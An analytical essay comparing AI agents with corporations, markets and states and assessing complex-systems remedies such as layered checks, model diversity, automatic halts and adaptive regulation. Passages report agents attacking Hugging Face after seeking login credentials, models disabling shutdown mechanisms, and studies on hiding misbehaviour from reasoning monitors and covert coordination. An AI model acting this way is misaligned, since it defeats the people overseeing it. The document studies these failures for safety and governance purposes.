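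Counting shared features is a poor way to judge an analogy. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but they are not enough to produce life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that some similarities are irrelevant to the conclusion, and that nobody has found a general rule for weighing them.

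Hesse required that the features two systems share be causally related to the result someone expects to carry over, and that no essential part of the cause be among the systems' known differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this too strict for science in general. In 1749, for example, Benjamin Franklin reasonably guessed that metal points would attract lightning because lightning resembled laboratory electricity in many ways. But Franklin only needed a reason to run an experiment, while anyone who relies on a lesson before testing it needs to know the mechanism.

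Some companies change their auditors every few years. If the change helps because auditors grow too friendly with their clients, it has no purpose for an AI auditor that forgets each audit when it ends. If it helps because a new auditor notices different mistakes, replacing one copy of a model with another would achieve little, but switching to a different model might help.

An analogy can also hold for a simple case and fail for a slightly harder one. Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus like planets, worked for hydrogen, which has one electron. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it failed for atoms with more than one.

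### Corporations, markets and states as superintelligences

A *superintelligence* is an intellect far more capable than people in almost every field. Some writers argue that corporations, markets and states are already misaligned superintelligences. The essay *The UFAI among us* (short for "unfriendly AI") describes a corporation as an AI that uses people as components, and suggests that its goals could differ widely from theirs.

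Such goals can develop without anyone choosing them. A gym might track how many members cancel each month and keep any change to its telephone menu that lowers the number. After 50 changes, cancelling might take an hour and five transfers, although no employee set out to trap anyone. Markets can also produce results that nobody chose, as in the flash crash.

Institutions can also resist correction. American tobacco companies publicly disputed the harm of smoking for decades, and in 1994 the heads of seven of them told Congress they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Replacing one of these executives would probably have changed little, because the board would have wanted a successor who protected the same profits.

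AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* accepts the comparison between corporations and superintelligence only in a limited sense. It uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between superintelligence that comes from speed, from better thinking, and from many minds working together. Corporations come closest to the third kind, collective superintelligence, but Bostrom reserved that term for groups much more powerful than any that exist.

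In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the dangers of advanced AI, rejects most of the comparison between corporations and superintelligent AI. He argues that a corporation far outperforms its members only on work they can divide. Boeing's engineers can design a much better airliner than any one of them could alone. But if a company the size of Microsoft had played Go in 2010, it would have done little better than its strongest player. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move.

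Corporations pursue their goals less consistently than the comparison with AI systems suggests. An executive may drop a profitable but illegal plan because he could go to prison. Tobacco company staff sell a product that kills customers, but they would probably refuse to carry out a plan that would kill the staff themselves. A corporation also has to deal with rivals, customers and governments, all made up of people who think as fast as its own staff.

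Yudkowsky contrasts corporations with an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips. It could act faster than people could react, improve its own algorithms, and run more cooperating copies of itself as it gained computing power. If these differences matter, the comparison with corporations can't show that a superintelligence would be no more dangerous than a large company. It also doesn't show that corporations are the real danger and AI a distraction.

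This reply is less informative about existing groups of AIs, because the imaginary AI has every advantage at once. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were fast and numerous, but they communicated in written messages, as office workers do, and sometimes interfered with one another. Such groups have to be compared with human institutions one feature at a time.

### Models as social technologies

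In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues also compare AI with institutions, but they do not treat either as a superintelligence. They argue that large models, like writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, are a way for people to use information that others have accumulated, and are not primarily intelligent agents.

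When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and canneries use less of it without needing to know which mine has closed. That price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, but leaves out nearly all the detail. A language model similarly condenses a vast amount of text into short answers.

This comparison rests on a mechanism that human institutions and AI systems share, and it raises practical questions that debates about machine goals can miss, such as who controls the summary of people's writing and whether those people get paid. Culture might also become more uniform if millions of people consult the same few models.

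The comparison is less useful for AI agents, which can do things that a price cannot, such as search for login credentials when a task proves impossible. Farrell and his co-authors could answer that OpenAI's agents learned about hacking from human writing, and that people chose to launch them. Both points are true, but neither would have helped OpenAI's staff predict the attack on Hugging Face. The history of printing is a better guide to how AI might spread through society than to what a thousand agents will do when they cannot complete a task.

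### Copies and speed

Committees often judge better than individuals because their members make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Suppose *n* members make estimates with errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their estimates is then as good as averaging this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 members | Worth of 1,000 members |
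|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the errors in a thousand opinions have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as accurate as the average of two independent opinions. Colleagues' errors are correlated partly because they often have similar training and read the same news. Copies of a model share everything they learned before release, so their errors are likely to be more strongly correlated than colleagues' errors are. A developer can make the copies differ by giving them different information or instructions, but anyone relying on a committee of agents would first need to measure how often its members make the same mistake.

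Because copies of a model are alike, a developer who finds a fault can correct it in all of them at once, whereas a bank can't retrain all its staff overnight. But an update can also give every copy a new fault, much as CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed millions of computers.

Groups of AI agents can also act much faster than human institutions. As Yudkowsky points out, a corporation is no faster than its employees at work that has to happen in sequence. Suppose a decision requires 100 messages, each answering the one before. It would take two and a half 40-hour weeks if people spent an hour on each message, but about 17 minutes if agents spent ten seconds.

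Many human safeguards depend on events moving slowly. A board that meets monthly can stop a bad project that develops over a year, and a journalist may have time to expose it. One of the Hugging Face agents gave its peers less than a minute to object. Safeguards that depend on people noticing a problem in time are unlikely to carry over to AI systems. Automatic safeguards, such as the brief trading pause during the flash crash, are more promising. Speed matters less when agents have to wait for slow events such as a delivery or a court decision.

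### Refusal, punishment and private thoughts

Large institutions need many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the Soviet hardliners' coup collapsed soon afterwards.

Suppose an illegal plan needs 20 people, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the planners instead use 20 copies of a model that all make the same choice, and the chance that they report it is 10%, the plan stays secret 90% of the time. A model that reliably refused would stop the plan, unless the planners could switch to a more compliant one.

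Punishment may also be less effective on AI agents than on people. Fines and prison deter executives because they want money and freedom. Ending one agent's run may have no deterrent effect if a thousand copies continue, and some of the Hugging Face agents volunteered to have their runs ended.

A court may also struggle to decide which agent is responsible. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, proposes a legal form called the "A-corp", modelled on the corporation. An A-corp could pay damages to victims, but the threat of a fine would change an agent's behaviour only if the agent cared about the company's money. Developers can retrain an agent instead of punishing it if they know about the misbehaviour and control the model.

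Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives investigators an advantage they don't have with people, who can keep their plans to themselves. METR, for example, could read the Hugging Face agents' reasoning, whereas a regulator investigating a price-fixing cartel has to rely on e-mails and confessions.

The advantage of being able to read an agent's reasoning may not last. Großmann cites Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that monitoring written reasoning helped to detect misbehaviour, but that training models against the monitor could encourage them to hide the misbehaviour. By his account, Sumeet Motwani and colleagues (2024) also showed that agents can coordinate secretly through innocent-looking messages, and Neil Kale and colleagues (2026) found monitoring less reliable when agents know about it. How well regulators can see what agents are planning may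 therefore depend on how companies train those agents.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A company needs workers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, competition encourages companies and governments to use it. People then lose the influence that came from being needed, even if no AI system seeks power.

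These losses could reinforce one another. Companies that rely on AI could use their profits to lobby for laws that favour automation. If AI also produced most news and entertainment, it could help persuade people to accept those laws. An earlier essay, *Ascended Economy?* (2016), describes a possible result, in which automated companies expand without any human purpose. It compares this economy to a strategy game in which players mine resources to build weapons, which they use to conquer territory and mine more resources.

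A government funded by oil needs less from its taxpayers, so it may have less reason to listen to them. Countries with large oil revenues provide a partial test of this idea. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001) found that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered a major oil field in 1969, and it has remained one.

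This evidence gives some hope that strong institutions can survive when a government no longer depends on taxing its citizens' work. But even the richest oil state needs people to run its offices and serve in its army. A largely automated state might not need them, and no such state has existed.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment would require people to lose both meaningful influence over the future and every realistic means of regaining it. People already delegate many decisions, for example to central banks, but keep the power to change the rules. Delegating decisions to AI would permanently disempower people only if they lost that power too.

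In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, agrees that cultures have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that AI could remove this constraint. But he thinks the most convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment argument either require misaligned AI or leave power in the hands of a few people. A shareholder with a loyal AI adviser does not lose her income when the company replaces its workers.

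One answer to Davidson is that someone who lives entirely on dividends has a less secure income than a worker, because she depends on the state to protect her property, while a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage. Kulveit also asks whom a government's AI systems would obey. If they obeyed the president, the result would be close to a dictatorship. If they obeyed the state as an institution, officials might merely approve decisions they no longer shaped, much as Britain collects taxes in the name of a king who has no say in how to spend them. Davidson asks in turn why the officials would not foresee this and change the systems' goals.

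Rulers rarely lose power without a fight. In England, Parliament's forces defeated Charles I in a civil war before his execution in 1649, and James II fled after an invasion in 1688. People who saw themselves losing control to AI might fight back too.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) similarly objects that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. Societies notice changes and react to what they believe about them. A false rumour that a bank is failing can ruin it if enough customers withdraw their money. In the same way, fear of AI could lead to strikes, bans or political movements that interrupt or reverse automation. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of extremely advanced AI. He does not find this prospect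 reassuring, since the conflict itself could do great damage.

How much this objection weakens the argument depends on timing. A strike loses almost all its power once employers no longer need the strikers. *How to Count AIs* maintains that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. But voters' choices matter only if officials and police carry them out, which currently requires a great many people to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues identify a real source of human influence that AI could remove, but they do not establish that people would fail to protect themselves while they still had it.

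### Whether alignment carries over to groups

Kulveit and Davidson disagree partly about whether well-behaved AI systems would produce a society that serves people. Großmann argues that this is not guaranteed, because alignment "does not compose". In his view, developers who have aligned a single model must establish alignment again for a group of agents, and again when that group deals with people and institutions.

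He relies on four studies for the step from models to groups, including the experiments on conformity and on agent teams described earlier. Mason Nakamura and colleagues (2026) found that private communication could lead agents with a shared goal to pursue conflicting goals and could reduce the group's performance. Agents that discussed colluding did not always do so. Tanav Singh Bajaj and colleagues (2026) found that changing the order in which agents interacted could substantially alter the group's decision, even with the same models and prompts.

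Großmann acknowledges that these studies define alignment in different ways, and that none established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The studies show that safety training or a shared goal does not guarantee good behaviour by a group, but they do not include a case in which fully aligned agents formed a harmful group. The effect of interaction order is also weak evidence about alignment, because changing the order can change a decision without making it worse.

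A simple game illustrates the general point without an experiment. Two fishing companies each have an AI agent that serves its company perfectly. The agents choose how heavily to fish, and the companies earn the following amounts.

| | Company B fishes lightly | Company B fishes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Company A fishes lightly | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 5, B earns 12 |
| Company A fishes heavily | A earns 12, B earns 5 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

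Each agent earns more for its client by fishing heavily, whatever the other does, so both fish heavily and each client earns 7. The agents are aligned with their own clients but not with the clients' shared interest. If both agents aimed to maximise the clients' combined earnings, they would fish lightly and each client would earn 10. Whether alignment carries over to a group therefore depends partly on whose interests its members serve.

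As an example of effects on society, Großmann cites a study of predictive policing by Danielle Ensign and colleagues (2018). Police record more crime where they patrol, and software that learns from the records sends more police to the same places. This feedback loop can run out of control even if the police accurately record the crime rate wherever they go. Someone checking each day's records would find nothing wrong, because the problem comes from using them to choose the next day's patrols.

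Großmann infers that certifying a model cannot permanently guarantee society's safety. His examples support this conclusion, but they do not show how often groups of aligned agents would cause harm, or that they would do worse than groups of people, who can form harmful organisations even when most members mean well.

Aligned agents might be easier to govern. They would have no careers or reputations of their own to protect, and could warn their clients about a policy's likely results. The fishing agents could show each other their instructions, propose a limit on catches and accept constant monitoring, which rival captains might refuse. Their clients would have good reason to agree, since both would earn 10 instead of 7.

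The comparison between human institutions and AI systems depends on whether more intelligence makes agreement easier. In a comment on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors claims, but is not certain, that even fully aligned personal AI representatives would not necessarily solve collective problems. In the comment's example, AI diplomats for neighbouring states in an arms race might negotiate an end to it, or each might rush to commit to a threat before the others could.

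Researchers could begin to test this by having groups of people and groups of AI agents play the fishing game. They could let some groups inspect one another's instructions or sign binding agreements, then compare how often each kind of group settled on light fishing.

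## Remedies drawn from complex-systems science and how they have fared

Researchers who expect AI to fail in the same ways as other complex systems have proposed five main remedies: layered safeguards, diversity, automatic halts, hazard analysis of whole organisations, and early, adaptable regulation. Measured results on AI models exist only for layering and diversity. Hazard analysis has been demonstrated in a worked example about an imaginary AI company. The case for automatic halts and early regulation rests on comparisons with markets and epidemics.

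### Layered safeguards

If three independent safeguards each fail 1% of the time, all three fail together one time in a million. If they also share a flaw that disables all of them 0.1% of the time, they fail together about one time in a thousand. Making each safeguard ten times as reliable would barely change the rate of joint failure, but halving the time that the shared flaw disables them would nearly halve it.

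Nuclear engineers allow for shared flaws with a *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures that also disable its backup. If two pumps each fail 1% of the time and the beta factor is 5%, both fail about once in 1,700 attempts, instead of once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out all but one of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators.

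Designing components separately does not guarantee that they will fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) gave 27 programmers the same specification and ran their programs on a million test cases. Most of the programs failed less than once in a thousand tests. But on 1,255 of the tests, two or more programs failed, far more often than would be expected if their failures were independent.

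AI companies also layer alignment techniques, because no single one is dependable enough. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examined whether seven techniques would fail under the same seven conditions. Three that fit easily into current training shared most of their weaknesses. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly. The second is a variant that uses an AI model as the rater. The third is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.

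Dung and Mai judge that five conditions could cause all three techniques to fail: extreme or sudden gains in capability, deception that begins early in training, emergent misalignment, tasks whose results are hard to check, and good behaviour that does not carry over to new situations.

Debate and representation engineering appear to be a more promising combination. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. This might expose a deceptive model, but it fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering alters the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty. Collusion would not affect it, but a model that was already deceptive might evade it. Together the two methods would cover most of the conditions, though neither ensures good behaviour in new situations.

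These are judgements, not measurements, and the paper's table and text are inconsistent about two of the techniques. Techniques can also share a weakness without failing together. For example, if deception defeats each of two techniques half the time, and does so independently, it defeats both a quarter of the time. Dung and Mai's analysis shows where to look for joint failures, but not how often to expect them.

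Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint failures among checks on an AI agent's proposed actions. One check used 174 fixed rules to look for patterns in the text of the proposed action. The others were language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that a check should have blocked.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
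|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge failed almost independently, but the two judges missed many of the same actions. A check's accuracy was also a poor guide to how much it improved the combined safeguards. An extra set of rules reduced the rule list's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that groups of three judges had missed. A company therefore needs to test its safeguards together.

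Checks that have nothing else in common can still fail together because the same cases are hard for all of them. Suppose 90% of dangerous actions are easy to recognise and each judge misses 1% of them, while 10% are hard and each judge misses half. Each judge then misses 5.9% overall. Two judges with nothing else in common would both miss 2.5% of dangerous actions, compared with 0.35% if their errors were independent. Yang estimated that difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the link between the judges' errors, depending on how it was measured.

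Nobody in this experiment was trying to get past the checks, so the 1.3% figure is weak evidence of protection against a deliberate attack. An attacker who knew the fixed rules could avoid them, and even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in an area they were not designed for.

### Diversity

Some of the best evidence for diversity comes from farming. In Yunnan, China, Youyong Zhu and colleagues (2000) found that vulnerable rice grown among resistant rice had 94% less severe fungal disease and an 89% higher yield than vulnerable rice grown alone. One reason is that resistant plants block the fungus from spreading, which interrupts a cascade. Copies of an AI model can fail together because they share flaws, even if one failure doesn't cause another, so diversity would also have to remove those shared flaws.

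Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) studied *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they found that a shared algorithm can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than less accurate but independent judgements would.

Suppose two firms want to hire the same outstanding applicant. An algorithm overlooks her 10% of the time, while each firm's own recruiter overlooks her 20% of the time, independently of the other. If both firms notice her, she picks one at random. A firm that switches to the algorithm raises its chance of hiring her from 48% to 54% if its rival keeps a recruiter, and from 44% to 45% if its rival has already switched. Both firms therefore switch, and each ends up with a 45% chance instead of 48%. The chance that neither hires her rises from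 4% to 10%, because when the algorithm overlooks her, both firms miss her.

Using models from different companies may not restore independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Random choice would have given 33% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

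Committees of models therefore gain less than their size suggests. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together the copies got 67.6% of questions right, while one copy alone got 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Different models did better in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), where 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five of them improved reliability, but by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

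These measurements depend on what counts as independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two sets of questions with a statistical model that allows for each question's difficulty. The excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

This does not prove that the models err independently, because the method infers difficulty from the models' own mistakes. If every model has the same blind spot, the method treats the affected questions as hard. Jo and colleagues showed this with 40 similar programs that predicted people's incomes. The programs' errors looked unrelated when analysed alone, but looked related once the analysis included other kinds of program.

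When the models on a committee err together, the choice of remedy depends on the cause. If some questions are hard for every language model, adding a model from another company will not help much. A different kind of check might help, as Yang's fixed rules did.

Diversity can also reduce accuracy. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which language models ranked applicants. Firms did worst when they all used the same model, as the theory of monoculture predicts. But they did best when they used the newest models from several companies, even though a random mix of models was more diverse. Applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the same people received several offers and could choose.

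A varied group also contains more kinds of flaw. If ten agents are copies of one model that has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, there is a 1% chance that they all have it and a 99% chance that none do. If they are ten different models, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed is almost 10%, though it is extremely unlikely that all ten are. Diversity therefore helps more when harm requires many agents to fail at once, as in a majority vote, than when one agent can do the damage, for example by leaking a password.

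Different decision-makers may also work against each other. In 2002, an airliner's automatic warning system told its crew to climb over Überlingen in southern Germany, while an air traffic controller told them to descend. The crew obeyed the controller. Another aircraft's crew followed their own warning system's instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people. AI agents from different companies could clash similarly if each follows a sensible rule that the others do not expect. Tests in which models answer questions separately cannot detect such clashes.

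### Automatic halts

A halt gives people time to respond before a failure spreads further. American exchanges pause share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, pause it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the 7% rule paused trading on four days. Each time, trading resumed and continued until the normal close. On the worst of these days, the index ended 12% down without having reached the 13% threshold.

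China introduced a similar rule in January 2016. A 5% fall in its CSI 300 index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. The index hit both thresholds on the rule's first trading day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after it opened. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

One explanation is the *magnet effect*, in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it, and their selling triggers it. After China's first pause, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market, so anyone who waited risked being unable to sell. The first two American thresholds are six points apart.

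Closely spaced thresholds had caused trouble earlier in the United States. On 27 October 1997, a fall of about 4.5% in the Dow Jones index paused trading for half an hour. Within half an hour of trading resuming, the fall reached the next threshold, at about 7%, and the market closed for the day. The exchanges adopted wider thresholds the following year.

These episodes fit the magnet effect but do not prove it. China's market was more volatile, so a 5% fall was less unusual there. In 2020, central banks' emergency measures also helped calm American markets. An industry working group later concluded that the American halts had worked as intended, but its members included the exchanges that ran the halts.

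None of the experiments on groups of AI agents described earlier tested an automatic halt. To use one, a company would need a measure of trouble as clear as a share index, such as the number of attempts per minute to reach forbidden websites. Agents that knew what level triggered the halt might respond as traders do, by rushing to act before the halt or by staying just below the trigger. They might also disable the halt, as some models did in the shutdown experiments.

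A halt helps more against a cascade, such as the flash crash, than against a common cause, such as CrowdStrike's faulty file. People also have to use the halt to fix the underlying problem, which OpenAI had not fully done when it resumed testing its agents in July 2026.

### Hazard analysis of the whole organisation

Leveson's method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is a way to find hazards in how people and machines control one another, including hazards that arise when every part works as designed. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each process and what information the controller gets back. For each control action, such as closing a valve, they consider what happens if it is missing, wrong, or badly timed, or if it lasts too long or not long enough. Finally, they look for what could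 cause each of these problems.

At Three Mile Island, such an analysis would have drawn attention to the misleading valve light in the control room.

Engineers use STPA in aviation, car-making, railways and defence. Leveson describes a comparison by the Electric Power Research Institute in which experts applied several methods to the design of a nuclear plant. Only STPA identified the scenario of a real accident at the plant that the analysts did not know about. This is encouraging, but it is a single case reported by the method's inventor.

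Google tried using STPA to improve the reliability of its services. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Google made that judgement after the incidents, so hindsight may have made the defects seem easier to act on than they would have been beforehand.

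Mylius applied the method to an imaginary AI company whose staff research secret computer code with an agent that may not be trustworthy. In one scenario, the security team detects an attempted leak but delays shutting the agent down. Mylius traces the delay to three causes that testing the AI model alone would not reveal: pressure to finish urgent research, a belief that closer monitoring will be enough, and the team's lack of authority to overrule research managers.

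In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff also let a test continue after a security alert. The resemblance suggests that decisions about stopping a test deserve this kind of analysis. However, OpenAI's account points to a failure to understand the alert's importance rather than commercial pressure.

Mylius did not examine a real company or compare STPA with another method, and acknowledges that other systematic methods might find the same causes. STPA also gives no probabilities, so it cannot show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In a fairer test, two teams would analyze the same real AI system with different methods, and their lists of hazards would then be compared with the incidents that followed.

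### Early and adaptive regulation

Kolt and colleagues propose that governments act early, on a scale that matches the spread of AI, and revise their rules as they learn. They also want governments to require less evidence before intervening. For example, a regulator might tighten safety standards when interim tests reveal a dangerous ability, without waiting for the final results.

Kolt and colleagues' main argument is a comparison with pandemics. If infections double every three days, a two-week delay multiplies them by about 25. They argue that the harm from delay can multiply in this way, while the downsides of early action often only add up.

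Research on Covid-19 supports the claim about delay. Using a model of the American epidemic, Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman (2020) estimated that starting the same restrictions a week earlier would have prevented roughly half of the deaths recorded by early May 2020. The figure comes from a simulation, but it is based on data about how fast the disease was spreading.

AI regulators rarely have such data, and not every AI failure grows like an epidemic. A flaw in a popular model can reach millions of users on the day of release, before anyone can contain it. A regulator would have to act before release, when there is least evidence of harm. The epidemic comparison fits better when one agent's discovery spreads to others, as it did in the Hugging Face attack, or when agents copy themselves.

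Suppose an early restriction does 10 units of harm and limits the damage from a possible danger to 5 units. If the danger is real and waiting would let the damage grow to 125, acting early prevents 120 units of damage, so it is worthwhile when the danger is more than about 8% likely. If waiting would let the damage grow only to 7, acting early does more harm than it prevents, even when the danger is certain. Whether to act early therefore depends on how fast the damage grows and how likely the danger is, which Kolt and colleagues leave for future work on particular settings. The harm from acting early can also compound, for example if the restriction delays a technology that would have sped up other research.

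Kolt and colleagues warn that human supervision may not work for widely used AI tools because it would have to cover so many organisations and settings. They think automated supervision may become necessary despite its risks. One risk is correlated errors. Kim and colleagues found that language models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

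David Collingridge described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is hard to change. Early rules may therefore target the wrong danger, and can become hard to remove. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of self-propelled road vehicles. Parliament soon relaxed the flag rule, but light vehicles still needed someone walking ahead until 1896.

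Kolt and colleagues propose making rules easy to revise. A law could expire after a few years unless the legislature renewed it, but this would create uncertainty for companies and a regular opportunity for lobbying. Rules that are easy to change can also disappear before anyone learns whether they work. President Trump, for example, revoked the 2023 US executive order on AI after 15 months.

Companies also adapt to rules. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that they may split or relabel products to avoid a strictly regulated category, which moves the harm elsewhere. This is plausible, but the paper gives no data on how often it happens. In *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, Paz (2025) applies lessons from research on university dropout to AI regulation because both involve feedback and adaptation. Almost every complex adaptive system has these features,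 so they do not show that a method developed for universities would work on AI companies.

### Interactions between systems in current law

Kolt and colleagues criticise the European Union's AI Act for largely ignoring how unpredictably risks spread through connected systems. They cite its definition of *systemic risk*, which includes foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Their criticism is too strong because they leave out the end of the definition, which covers risks "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain includes the businesses that build products on a model.

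Other parts of the Act address interactions directly. Systems that it classes as high-risk must be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. Providers must monitor these systems after release and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems.

The Act leaves a gap because it ties systemic risk to the most capable general-purpose models. Many agents running on smaller models could together cause a cascade even if none of those models met the definition. Each provider is responsible for its own system and may know little about its competitors' agents. The Act's scientific panel can alert the European Commission to a danger, but its alerts concern individual general-purpose models.

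California's 2025 law on frontier models has a similar limit. It defines catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so it does not cover smaller harms that accumulate gradually.

Financial regulation had the same gap before the 2008 crisis because regulators supervised banks mainly one at a time. In 2010 the European Union created the European Systemic Risk Board to monitor the financial system as a whole. An equivalent body for AI would need information from many companies about how their agents interact, including failures that each company considers too small to report.
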